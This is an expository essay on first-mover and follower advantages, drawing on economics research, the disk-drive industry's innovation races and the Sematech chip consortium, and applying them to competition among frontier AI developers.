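# First-mover and follower advantages in frontier AI development, and the role of standards and cooperation

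## What it is worth to be first, and to be second

A first-mover advantage is any gain a company has because it acted earlier than its rivals, rather than because its product is better. A follower advantage, or second-mover advantage, is any gain a company has because others acted earlier and bore costs or risks that it avoids. The disposable diaper market offered both. Chux became the first brand on the market in 1950, and its maker bore the cost of finding out whether parents would buy disposable diapers. Procter & Gamble could learn from eleven years of Chux sales before it launched Pampers in 1961. Procter & Gamble was leading the category when Golder and Tellis (1993) traced the category's history in *Pioneer Advantage*.

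Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Among the companies that build them, the leader is the one with the most capable product, and followers are those behind it that are still competing. The leader pays for research, including research that fails, and for teaching customers what the technology is good for. Followers can benefit from much of that research and teaching at a lower cost. Economists and marketing researchers began studying how much followers save, and what leaders gain by going first, long before companies sold chatbots.

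A spillover is knowledge that one company pays for and others can use without paying. If one bakery tries opening on Sundays, nearby bakeries can see whether customers come. Spillovers help followers, while switching costs help whichever company got the customer first. Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time or quality by moving to another supplier, such as the afternoon it takes to redirect a salary and regular payments after changing banks. A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it or build for it, as a messaging app does when a user's friends join. A network effect favours the largest company and only indirectly the earliest one, and a shared technical standard can spread the benefit over several companies' products.

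### Where the advantages come from

Most later work starts from the classification in *First-Mover Advantages*, by the management scholars Lieberman and Montgomery (1988). They traced a first mover's gains to technological leadership, the pre-emption of scarce assets, and its position with buyers. A company that starts producing earlier learns earlier how to do it cheaply, and it may also hold patents or secrets. It can take the best sites, the few good suppliers or the obvious spot in a product range before anyone else bids for them. It also wins customers while they have nobody else to buy from. Some of those customers then face switching costs, and others have a reason to stay because they know the first brand works and don't know whether the second one does.

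Their list of first-mover disadvantages is also a list of advantages for late entrants. A follower can free-ride on the first mover's investments through the spillovers already described. It can also wait until others have found out what the market wants. After the middle of the nineteenth century, soft-drink buyers moved from lemon to ginger ale to cola, and new companies took the lead as tastes changed. A sharp change in technology can let newcomers enter in a way that was not possible when the leader built its factories. The last disadvantage is inertia, since a leader with a profitable old product may be slow to replace it. Moving slowly may even be the right choice if the leader's money would earn more elsewhere.

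Ten years later, Lieberman and Montgomery revised their argument in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998). They gave more room to network effects, which can turn the pioneer's product into the industry standard. They also noted that habits, switching costs and network effects all depend on customers' preferences or costs, which favour the pioneer but do not belong to it. They were more cautious about timing too, because a company that enters an uncertain market early may spend its money on the wrong assets. Nor do companies end up first or second at random. Those that are good at developing products have reason to go first, and those that are good at manufacturing and marketing have reason to wait until the uncertainty has gone. One study of 171 entrants partly supported this. Followers did have stronger marketing skills, but research skill had no visible effect on timing, and the overall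 quality of pioneers and followers was about the same. Anyone who compares pioneers with followers is therefore comparing different kinds of company as well as different entry dates.

Lieberman and Montgomery found a few regularities in the studies published in the decade after their 1988 paper. Order of entry affects market share, but the effect fades with time and grows with the length of the lead. It is also weaker than the effects of price and advertising, so a follower with enough money can overtake the first mover. They stood by their 1988 worry that the concept of first-mover advantage might be "too general and definitionally elusive to be useful" for empirical research, and Lieberman still reported no consensus in a later encyclopedia entry.

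Lieberman and Montgomery interpret a survey of companies by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), and a later extension of it, as evidence that learning and lead time typically matter more than patents for keeping the returns from research.

### Why the inventor may not be the one who profits

Developing a technology early does not guarantee profiting from it, and the economist David Teece gave the standard account of why in 1986. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece asked why technically advanced companies, and even whole nations, sometimes fail to capture the benefits of their advances.

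Teece's answer starts from the fact that an invention earns nothing on its own. Somebody has to manufacture it, distribute it, service it and put a trusted name on it, and he called the means of doing so complementary assets. If the invention is hard to copy, because a patent holds or the method stays secret, the inventor is the only source. It can hire a factory and a sales force, or take its time building them, and keep most of the profit. If copying is easy, several companies can soon supply the invention, so no buyer or distributor has to pay much for it. If only a few sales networks reach the customers, the profit then goes to the companies that own those networks, even if they invented nothing.

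The CT scanner is the usual example of a follower overtaking a first mover. The British company EMI sold the first one in the early 1970s and left the business within about ten years. General Electric, which already sold X-ray machines to hospitals and had the staff to maintain them, took the lead.

An inventor's advantage depends on how easy the invention is to copy and whether the other assets needed to bring it to market are scarce. If anyone can rent those assets, as anyone can rent a warehouse, owning them gives no advantage. An inventor with a weak patent and no distribution should build or buy the scarce assets before imitators arrive, or find a partner while it still has something the partner can't get elsewhere.

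### What it costs to copy

Teece's account depends on how cheap copying is, which the economist Edwin Mansfield had estimated with Schwartz and Wagner in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). They gathered data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-east of the United States. For each product, they compared the cost of the original with the cost of a legal imitation, from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating company estimated what a copy would cost.

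Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation on average and took about 70% as long. For about half the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original innovation. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much, often because the innovator had built up know-how over years of making related products that was not in any patent and that a rival had to acquire from scratch. Patents raised the cost of copying by a median of only 11%, though by about 30% for prescription drugs. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

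All 48 products had reached the market, so the ratio leaves out projects the innovator paid for but never sold. A follower saves on those as well. The 65% figure therefore probably understates how much a follower gains by waiting, at least where failures are common and visible from outside.

In a separate study of 17 industrial innovations, Mansfield and his co-workers found a median rate of return of 25% to the company that innovated and 56% to society as a whole. The gap is a rough measure of how much value escapes the innovator, but customers receive some of it through lower prices, so not all of it is spillover to rivals.

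### How the pioneers fared

Until the 1990s, most research on market share found an advantage for the first entrant. Much of it used PIMS, a database in which businesses describe themselves. Self-described pioneers in PIMS held about 30% of their markets. A separate study of consumer brands found that the second entrant's share was 71% of the pioneer's, and the third's was 58%.

Golder and Tellis distrusted the survey databases because they leave out pioneers that have gone out of business, and because a company that has dominated its market for decades may sincerely believe that it started it. In the PIMS data, 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers, sometimes several in one category. Golder and Tellis instead used accounts written when each market was new, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books to cover 50 product categories. They could identify the first company to sell the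 product in 36 of these. They chose many of the categories in a way that favoured pioneers. Twelve came from a list of brands that had kept their position for sixty years, and seven more had a famous pioneer, such as Xerox in copying or Polaroid in instant photography.

Pioneers still did badly. Golder and Tellis also tracked "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. On average, these companies entered 13 years after the pioneer, and five years after it in markets that began after the Second World War.

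| | Failed | Average market share | Leading the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market pioneers (Golder and Tellis) | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Early leaders (Golder and Tellis) | 8% | 28% | 53% |
| Self-described pioneers (PIMS) | not in the data | about 30% | almost half |

Half of the post-war pioneers lost the lead within about five years. Pioneers failed 67% of the time in durable goods and 28% of the time in goods that people buy every week, a gap that Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change in durables.

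The surviving pioneers in their sample had an average share of 19%. Including failed companies therefore accounts for roughly half of the 20-point gap between their figure and the older one, and they attributed most of the rest to early leaders whom the surveys had mistaken for pioneers. Lieberman and Montgomery questioned the effect of including failed companies, citing a statistical review of 90 published tests. It found that the choice of industry, the use of market share as the measure and the neglect of companies' other strengths all made a first-mover advantage more likely to appear, while omitting failed companies made no significant difference. But the review covered only whether each result was positive or negative, and omitting failed companies could double the size of an advantage without changing its sign.

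A harder objection concerns what counts as a market. Golder and Tellis named 3M's Thermofax as the first office copier and Xerox as a latecomer, but Thermofax needed coated paper. If plain-paper copying was a new market, Xerox was its pioneer and one of the best examples of a first-mover advantage on record. Golder and Tellis answered that with narrow enough categories, every leader becomes the pioneer of something and no evidence could count against the theory. Both points seem right, so the 47% depends on how one defines the market.

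The early-leader row needs more caution than it usually gets. Golder and Tellis chose companies that had already gained the largest share, so the row leaves out followers that entered late and failed. It therefore can't be used to estimate a company's odds if it waits. Golder and Tellis had found that older studies of pioneers left out failures in the same way. The row does support their reading that committing large resources when a market starts to grow matters more than being first in it.

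Golder and Tellis also measured market share, so a pioneer that made money could still count as a failure. The Los Angeles Times (1996) quoted a critic who thought their 47% failure rate was too high because many start-ups disappear by selling themselves at a good price. Golder and Tellis had already conceded that a pioneer might have earned a decent return before leaving the market. They later extended the work to 66 markets and reported on MarketingProfs that most pioneers fail in those too.

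*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which covers 36 product categories, found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use better technology. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared most about quality, but better where buyers cared about variety. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (Huff and Robinson, 1994) found that, among surviving brands of everyday consumer goods, a longer lead gave the pioneer a larger market share, and the second entrant took more than two decades to eliminate the difference.

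### A worked example

Mansfield's average is enough for a small model of the choice. A leader spends 100 to develop a product and a follower spends 65 to match it. The market yields 10 a month in total from the day the leader launches, and it lasts T months. The leader has it to itself for L months, and after that the two split it equally. Their profits are:

- Leader: 10L + 5(T − L) − 100
- Follower: 5(T − L) − 65

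The leader's profit minus the follower's is 10L − 35, where L is the lead in months. The two are equal at a lead of 3.5 months, and the leader does better with a longer one. The market's duration doesn't affect the difference, because both earn the same once the follower enters. The break-even lead is the follower's saving from copying divided by what the market yields in a month. It rises to six months if copying costs 40% of the original, and falls to one month if copying costs 90%.

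A lead of 3.5 months is short by the standards of the industries Mansfield studied. If a follower starts work only when the leader launches and needs 70% of the leader's development time, a product that took two years to develop gives the leader a lead of almost 17 months.

Now suppose some customers stay with the company they know, because of switching costs or habit, and the leader keeps 60% of the market after the follower arrives. The difference becomes 8L + 2T − 35. In a market that lasts 36 months this is 8L + 37, so the leader comes out ahead with any lead, even a single day. The same is true of any market that lasts longer than about 17 months. If the follower instead takes 60% because it has the better sales force, the leader needs a head start of almost nine months to break even in the 36-month market.

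The example leaves out most of what makes the choice hard. It counts only the cost of one successful project for the leader. If the leader also spent 100 on a dead end that the follower knew to avoid, the break-even lead under an equal split would rise from 3.5 months to 13.5. The example also assumes a full-sized market from the first day, but Golder and Tellis point out that sales are often still insignificant during the years when a pioneer is ahead. If the market yields only 2 a month while the leader is alone, the break-even lead is 17.5 months, even without the dead end.

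The comparison also leaves out prices. Two sellers usually compete, so the market's total value may fall when the second one arrives. Suppose it falls from 10 a month to 4, split equally. With a lead of 3.5 months in a market lasting 36 months, the leader and follower still do equally well, but each recovers only its development cost. Comparing them therefore can't show whether either should have entered.

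The example also includes only one version of the product, so it doesn't show which company has more reason to pay for a second, or whether the leader's experience with the first would make the second cheaper.

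## Disk drives and the question of who innovates more

A company with a successful product has to decide whether to pay to develop a better one. The leader's profits and experience could help it stay ahead, or its followers could have more to gain and work harder. Economists have often studied which happens in the hard disk drive industry, whose products store a computer's data on spinning magnetic disks.

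In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) recalls a friend's advice to study why great companies fail by looking at disk drive makers. The friend compared them to fruit flies, which geneticists study because they are born, mature and die within a day. Disk drive makers came and went quickly, and *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) counts 178 of them over 23 years. The industry also has a simple measure of technical progress, areal density, which is the number of bits stored per square inch of disk. According to *Strategic Knowledge Disclosure* (Lee, 2010), areal density grew by about 30% a year until 1991, 60% a year from 1992 to 1997, and 125% in 1998.

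Product generations are also easy to tell apart, because each brought a smaller disk, from 14 inches to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. Each new size meant rearranging the components and building new assembly lines. The Disk/Trend Reports, a trade publication, recorded the makers and their products every year, so researchers can avoid the weakness of older surveys of pioneers, which relied on surviving companies to say who came first.

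### Why so many leaders lost their place

Christensen (1993), in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, found that smaller, more specialised companies had displaced most of the large ones that established the industry. Few of the newcomers lasted either. In a later count by Christensen and two colleagues, which Lee cites, 100 of the 124 companies that entered between 1976 and 1990 had failed or sold themselves to other companies by the end of that period.

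Christensen's explanation is that the leading makers listened to their best customers, so they worked hard on the components those customers needed and paid little attention to new markets for smaller drives. Mainframe computers used 14-inch drives, for example, while minicomputers used 8-inch ones. Newcomers sold the smaller drives to the new markets and improved them until they could compete in the old markets. To check whether the established makers had become worse at design, Christensen compared how much performance each group got out of the same components and found no significant difference.

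Quantum was one of the most successful makers of 8-inch drives, but it missed the 5.25-inch generation almost completely. By 1986 its revenue was collapsing. It survived because it partly owned a separate company, Plus Development, which had designed a 3.5-inch drive. Quantum merged with Plus, put Plus's executives in charge and dropped the older sizes. By 1993 Quantum and Conner Peripherals had pushed Seagate into third place in drives for personal computers. Seagate had built its business on 5.25-inch drives.

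Being first with a new size did not guarantee success either. The Scottish company Rodime was the first to make 3.5-inch drives in volume, in 1983. Three years later it surprised its rivals by obtaining a patent on the idea of a 3.5-inch drive, and several of them paid for licences. But in 1991 it announced that it would file for bankruptcy and stop manufacturing, and a court later ruled some of its patent claims invalid.

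### Two theories of who has more to gain

Two economic theories make opposite predictions about a dominant company facing a newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) set out one in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, and Jennifer Reinganum (1983) set out the other in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*. Both arguments can be illustrated with an example in which a leader earns a profit of 10 a year from its current product. If the leader makes the new product, it will earn 16. If an entrant makes it instead, the leader will earn 2 and the entrant 12.

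If the leader expects nobody else to make the new product soon, innovating raises its profit from 10 to 16, a gain of 6. The entrant would gain 12, because it has no existing profit to replace. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this replacement effect in 1962, and business writers usually call it cannibalisation. Reinganum applied the idea to a race in which nobody knows when research will succeed. Spending more brings success sooner, but the leader then also loses its old profits sooner. The leader therefore spends less than the entrant if the new product is good enough to take over most of the market.

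Gilbert and Newbery considered a leader that knows the entrant will make the new product unless it does so first. The leader earns 16 if it pre-empts the entrant and 2 if it doesn't, so it gains 14 by pre-empting. The entrant would gain only 12, so the leader should be willing to outspend it. The leader has more to gain because it would avoid competition. One company selling everything earns 16, while two competing companies earn 14 between them.

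What the leader expects its rival to do decides which argument applies. Let p be the probability that the entrant makes the new product if the leader doesn't. The leader's gain from innovating is:

16 − [10(1 − p) + 2p] = 6 + 8p

This exceeds the entrant's 12 only if p is above 75%. A leader with a strong rival just behind it has more reason to innovate than the rival does, but a leader with no serious rival has less.

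The size of the improvement also matters. Suppose the new product is so good that nobody wants the old one. Whichever company makes it then earns 16 and the other earns nothing. The entrant's gain is now 16 and the leader's is 6 + 10p, so the leader has less reason to innovate unless it is certain that the entrant will succeed. This simple version treats p as fixed, but in a real race each company's spending depends on what it expects the other to spend.

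### Leaders and close followers

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, tested these ideas by studying which disk drive makers innovated. Companies that trailed the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's theory predicts. Lerner's analysis also accounted for technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and companies entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker where companies made drives for their own computers and where there were many entrants. In both cases a company may have less reason to respond to any particular rival.

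Being behind helped only up to a point. *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) cites Lerner's finding that in the 1970s and 1980s, followers close to the leader tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. The example above shows why. If each step costs 7, an entrant one step behind would spend 7 to earn 12, which makes sense. An entrant two steps behind would spend 14 to earn 12 and should give up.

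A Stanford working paper, *Differentiation, Variation and Selection* (Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues, 2004), covered a longer period, tracking the storage density of disk drive makers' products worldwide from 1965 to 1998. The technology leader in one year was less likely to innovate the next year than the companies just behind it. Companies with older technology also disappeared more slowly than they would in a winner-take-all race. This doesn't contradict Lerner, since distant followers can be more likely than close ones to leave the industry and still take years to do so.

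Carroll and colleagues had little success explaining these companies' survival by their choice of market position. Density fitted a random process better, in which each company improves by a percentage that doesn't depend on how advanced it already is. The same percentage is a larger absolute gain for a company that starts higher, so the process favours leaders on average, but luck can change the order in any year.

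Neither study can show what motivated the companies. A maker is most likely to hold the density record in the year it launches a new drive, and it may not have another ready the next year. It would then look less innovative than its rivals even if it were trying just as hard. Close followers may also improve faster because they can copy solutions the leader has already found, which is cheaper on average than finding them. Lerner's result fits Reinganum's theory, but it would also fit if every company were equally eager to innovate and catching up were easier than leading.

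*Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites studies beyond disk drives, by Khanna and by Czarnitzki and Kraft, that also found companies trying harder when they were behind. But in its own model, past research adds to a company's knowledge, which may make the next discovery easier for a leader, although the leader can also lose knowledge.

### Why existing makers were slow

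Igami measured the motives more directly, using the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. He chose these sizes because both went into desktop computers and so competed for the same buyers. Across all the generations in his data, only about half of the existing makers adopted the next size, and those that did were roughly two years slower than newcomers.

He first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes as prices changed, which shows how many sales of the old drive a new one would take away. He then worked out production costs and the profit each kind of company could expect with any given number of competitors. Finally, he estimated the one-off costs of adopting the new drive that best explained when companies adopted it, entered the industry or left it.

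With that model he could remove one motive at a time. To remove cannibalisation, he split each existing maker into two imaginary companies, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones, much as Quantum and Plus had been. To remove pre-emption, he made companies ignore the effect of their own decisions on the rest of the industry. The table shows how far existing makers lagged behind newcomers in each case. The gap is the difference between the percentages of existing makers and newcomers that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

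| Simulation by Igami | Average gap in adoption |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.3 percentage points |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 percentage points |
| No pre-emption | 16.5 percentage points |
| Same adoption cost for both groups | 51.7 percentage points |

Removing cannibalisation closes about half of the gap. The final version, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017), estimates that cannibalisation can explain at least 57% of it. Without pre-emption, the gap would have been more than 50% larger. Both theories therefore apply to this industry, but protecting old sales had more influence on the existing makers.

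The timing of adoption supports the pre-emption explanation. In the estimated model, an existing maker's yearly chance of adopting the new drive rose to 37% as demand was about to take off in 1988, and then dropped to 1%. By then about a dozen companies were making the new drive, and little profit was left for another.

Igami estimates that adopting the new drive cost existing makers less than half as much as it cost newcomers, which counts against the idea that large, old companies were simply too clumsy to change. But the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, most of which they could recover by selling the business. If that cost is left out, newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself.

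These results depend on strong assumptions, including that all companies foresee how demand and production costs will develop, which real ones couldn't. Igami also couldn't calculate reliable margins of error for the adoption costs. He counted a company as a possible newcomer only if it had announced a product, and most of those companies went on to enter. Leaving out the companies that gave up earlier makes newcomers as a group look quicker than they otherwise would.

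The age of a product generation may explain why some studies find that leaders lose their lead and others find that they keep it. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tests a racing model with data on disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Small companies sold their own products when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one. In mature generations they licensed their improvements to others, and the leaders tended to stay ahead.

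### What leaders taught their followers

Leading disk drive firms often disclosed their technology to rivals through patents, publications, announcements and joint research. Lee studied these disclosures from 1987 to 1999 and found an apparent spillover to followers, which were more likely to copy a leader's technology after the leader disclosed it. But leaders that disclosed more also released their next generation of products sooner, while followers took longer to release theirs.

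Lee infers that disclosure led followers to copy technology the leader already had, so they spent less effort developing something that might replace it. This is a plausible reason for a leader to share knowledge, but the evidence is also consistent with another explanation. A company with a strong research programme might both disclose more and launch its next product sooner, without the disclosure causing the earlier launch. If Lee is right, though, a follower can catch up on the current product and still fall behind on the next one.

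Employees also took knowledge with them when they left. Christensen found that former employees of existing makers started about 40 disk drive companies, around a quarter of all entrants over 20 years. One company, Shugart, had seven such descendants. Franco and Filson found that technologically advanced companies were the ones that produced these startups, and that size made no significant difference.

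They also argued that the employer may not lose by this. In their model, researchers expect to use what they learn at a more advanced company later, so they accept lower pay there, which compensates the company for the knowledge they take with them. The argument holds only if both sides know how much there is to learn, and a leader competing for scarce researchers might not be able to pay them less.

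### Is AI like disk drives?

If followers have more reason to innovate, the companies building frontier AI models are likely to stay close in capability. Leaders would then have little time for safety testing before a rival overtook them. If a leader has more reason to innovate, or if followers that fall too far behind give up, one company could gain a long lead and be able to slow down. The evidence from disk drives can help with this question only as far as the two industries are similar.

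Cannibalisation exists in AI, but it is probably weaker than in disk drives. When a company releases a better model, many of its customers switch from the old one, and subscribers who pay the same monthly price bring in no extra revenue. But the new model can often run on the same computers and reach the same customers, so the company isn't giving up a factory or a sales network.

The leader also can't count on keeping its old profits by waiting. With several capable rivals, the probability p in the example above is close to one, and Gilbert and Newbery's argument applies. The situation is different for a company with another business to protect. Google, for example, sells search advertising, and people who get an answer from a chatbot may not click on an advertisement.

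Igami's comparison is also between existing makers and newcomers, not between a leader and its followers. Most AI companies that trail the leader already sell older models of their own, so they face cannibalisation too, though with smaller sales they have less to lose. His 57% is therefore not an estimate of how much more slowly an AI leader will move than its followers.

The comparison between disk drives and frontier AI is weakest on entry into the industry. Scores of companies could afford to build a disk drive, and Igami assumed that the cost of adopting the new size fell by about 6% a year along with production costs. Training a frontier model has become more expensive with each generation, and few companies can pay for the computing power. Lerner's pattern was weaker when there were many entrants, so a small group of AI companies might race harder than the disk drive makers did. But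 several of these companies also build models for their own products, and the pattern was weaker among drive makers that built drives for their own products.

High costs also make distant followers more likely to give up, as they tended to in disk drives. The reward may still justify the cost for a company one step behind, but a company two steps behind has to pay for both steps unless it can skip or copy one.

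AI has no measure of performance as simple as bits per square inch. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are standard test questions or tasks, and a model that leads on one may trail on another. They can combine many benchmarks into a single score, but that score depends on which tests they include. Companies can also train their models to do well on popular tests. It's therefore harder to say who is leading in AI, and a follower can sometimes be the best choice for a particular group of customers.

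Even in disk drives, the simple measure could be misleading. The established makers had what their main customers wanted, and newcomers beat them with smaller drives that those customers didn't want at first. An AI company could make the same mistake by concentrating on the hardest benchmarks while another sold a cheaper model good enough for most work.

AI generations are also much shorter. An existing drive maker could adopt a new disk size two years after the newcomers and stay in business, while researchers usually measure leads in AI in months. A new AI model is more like a yearly improvement in storage density than a change of disk size, because it usually goes to the same customers and does more of what they already wanted. Lerner's and Carroll's work is therefore a better guide to AI than Igami's. It suggests that close followers will often overtake the leader, and that a leader pausing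 to protect its old product will benefit only briefly.

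## Sematech, where rival chipmakers shared the cost of research

A company has less reason to pay for research if its rivals can copy the results, but the company and its rivals can agree to share the cost. Fourteen American semiconductor companies did this in 1987 when they formed Sematech, a consortium for research on chip manufacturing. Its members, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Motorola, continued to compete with each other. The federal government paid almost half of Sematech's budget of about $200 million a year.

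### Why the companies worked together

In the early 1980s, Japanese companies took a large part of the world market from American chipmakers, especially in memory chips. Japan became the leading producer in 1985, according to *Federal Research* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. American companies were still strong in chip design, but Japanese factories had a higher yield, meaning that a larger share of their chips worked, so each working chip cost less to make.

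Japan also offered a model for joint research. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* recounts that Japanese chipmakers had worked together on research projects in the late 1970s, and that people in Japan and the United States thought these had greatly improved Japanese technology. American companies that tried something similar risked breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced that risk by partially exempting registered research consortia.

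In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the decline of American chipmakers could threaten national security. Congress then authorised the Department of Defense to contribute up to $100 million a year to Sematech.

*The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), a Congressional Budget Office report, set out the economic case for the consortium. A new way of making chips is relatively easy for others to adopt, so chipmakers preferred to spend on new designs. Many of the companies that made their manufacturing equipment were too small to do much research. Chipmakers spent only $200 million to $300 million a year on better manufacturing, and equipment makers spent about $500 million. Sematech's planned budget, then $250 million, would have raised the total by about a third.

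Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. They also sent engineers to Sematech's site in Austin, Texas, for six to 30 months at a time. Sematech could not sell chips and did not design them, and members could spend as much as they liked on their own research.

The founders planned to spend more than 80% of the budget inside Sematech, where they would build a factory to test new methods. In 1989 an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their own advanced factories from American suppliers. The suppliers might not have survived on so few orders, so Sematech moved money to them. By 1991 about 48% of its budget paid for outside research, mostly by suppliers, and Sematech was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity.

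LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving Sematech, and Harris did the same a year later. All three complained that Sematech had stopped developing processes for advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies. Sematech's support did not save GCA, a struggling Massachusetts equipment maker whose machines printed circuits onto silicon. GCA found too few buyers and closed its factory in 1993.

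### When joint research means more research

Sharing research does not always lead companies to do more of it. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two companies that do research to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. A fixed share of each company's research leaks and lowers the rival's costs too. Each company can decide on its own how much research to do, or the two can decide jointly, aiming to raise their combined profit.

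In this model, each company's sales depend on both companies' costs, but its own cost matters twice as much as its rival's. Suppose one company's research lowers its own cost per chip by $1. If 20% of the research leaks, the rival's cost falls by 20 cents. That makes up for only 40 cents of the first company's $1 reduction, so the rival is worse off. If 80% leaks, the rival's cost falls by 80 cents, which is enough to make up for a $1.60 reduction, so the rival is better off. The two effects cancel out when half the research leaks.

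A company that decides alone how much research to do ignores the effect on its rival. Companies that decide together take that effect into account. They do more research than they would separately if more than half of it leaks to the rival, and less if less than half does.

For a numerical example, suppose the price is $100 minus $1 for each chip the two companies sell. Each company's cost per chip starts at $40, and lowering it by x dollars takes 2x² dollars of research. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

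| Share of research that leaks | Research per company, decided separately | Research per company, decided jointly | Chip price, decided separately | Chip price, decided jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $93 | $38 | $54.55 | $56.52 |
| 50% | $65 | $65 | $54.29 | $54.29 |
| 80% | $41 | $107 | $54.55 | $51.22 |

If 80% of the benefit of each company's research leaks to its rivals, deciding on research jointly more than doubles the amount they do and lowers the price buyers pay. If only 20% leaks, joint decisions cut research by more than half and raise the price. If the companies also agreed on how many chips to sell, each would spend $143 on research in the 80% case, but the price would rise to about $62. This supports letting competitors cooperate on research while making them compete on sales.

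The model assumes the leakage rate stays the same when companies cooperate, but every member of a shared laboratory gets the results. In a 1990 correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin noted that leakage inside a consortium could reach 100%. They also expected early, general research to leak more than the development of particular products.

If members of a shared laboratory can each choose how much to contribute, each has a reason to let the others pay. Flamm and Wang report that this arrangement produces the least useful research of any in the standard models, while a shared laboratory with jointly agreed funding produces the most. Sematech's compulsory dues made it closer to the jointly agreed arrangement, although a member could leave with two years' notice.

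It is hard to say whether more than half of the research in chipmaking leaked. *Sematech* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) estimates that most production knowledge stays inside the company, though a significant part reaches others. That would suggest that less than half leaked. But the estimate covers what companies learn by making chips, which may be harder to copy than research results.

### What happened to members' research spending

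Irwin and Klenow tested Sematech's effect in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), using the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, six of which had been members. After Sematech opened, research spending rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales for members and from 7.4% to 11.3% for the others. Part of the increase among non-members could have come from new companies that spent heavily on research from the start, so Irwin and Klenow controlled for lasting differences between companies, their ages, their past spending and conditions in each year.

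Membership lowered research spending by an estimated 1 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points would come to about $300 million a year, which is 9% of the research spending of all the companies in the sample and more than Sematech's whole budget.

Members might have spent less because they avoided duplicating research. If 14 companies would each have run the same $10 million test, running it once at Sematech would save $130 million and still give every member the result. Members might instead have made less effort, as in the 20% row of the table, and learned less than they would have separately. Irwin and Klenow favoured the first explanation. They contrasted it with the idea that companies joined to commit one another to research whose results leak to rivals, a commitment that would have raised members' spending by up to 1% of sales.

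They also concluded that avoiding duplicate research did not justify a government subsidy, because companies benefit from avoiding it anyway. In *No Thanks For Sharing*, the magazine Reason used an early version of the study to argue that Sematech had not worked as intended.

The other results don't show which explanation is right. Members' profits as a share of sales rose by about five to seven percentage points relative to other companies', but profits would rise whether members avoided duplicate research or just did less research. Productivity would be a better test, since doing less research should eventually slow its growth. Members' productivity did grow faster after 1988, but it varied so much from year to year that Irwin and Klenow could not tell whether Sematech was the reason. They also asked all 14 current and former members about their research spending, but only five replied.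 Two said they had cut it because Sematech made their research more efficient, and three reported no effect.

When Flamm and Wang tried to reproduce Irwin and Klenow's study, they found that it had swapped two sets of results and that one estimate, published as a reduction of 1.04 points, should have been 0.01. An estimate that gave more weight to larger companies stayed at about 1.5 points. All the Sematech members in the sample made a broad range of chips, but only 11 of the 71 companies did, and 12 weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. After adding 46 companies and five more years of data, Flamm and Wang still found signs that Sematech had lowered its members' spending, but the estimates were imprecise and changed with the choice of companies and years.

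They also disputed that avoiding duplication must reduce research. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary work before a $50 million project that would earn $100 million. Neither would start alone, because it would spend $110 million to earn $100 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and makes a profit, so their combined research spending rises from zero to $160 million. Sematech could have had this effect on some projects while replacing research on others, and the study would show only the net result.

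The American industry recovered, but Sematech may deserve little of the credit. Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar fell sharply around the time Sematech began, that a trade agreement with Japan limited foreign competition, and that microprocessors were becoming more important than memory chips. Sematech's final report, *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, claims that the United States had regained leadership in chip manufacturing by 1992, but that year GAO expected American companies only to match the Japanese in equipment, and their costs were still higher.

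Better evidence of Sematech's value to its members is that they paid more in dues after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had before. But a consortium can be worth the dues to its members without benefiting other companies.

### The companies outside

Sematech's members had about 80% of American chipmaking capacity, but most American chipmakers did not belong. GAO interviewed executives at ten of them, and most said their companies were too small to afford the minimum dues. A company with $20 million in chip sales would have paid 5% of its sales, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%. Some small companies, such as Cypress Semiconductor, also said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more.

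Sematech's rules gave members a first-mover advantage at outsiders' expense. At first, an equipment maker that developed a machine with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license its discoveries for the first two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly. Sematech suspended the equipment rule in late 1991 and later dropped the licensing rule, although members could still get new machines six to nine months before anyone else.

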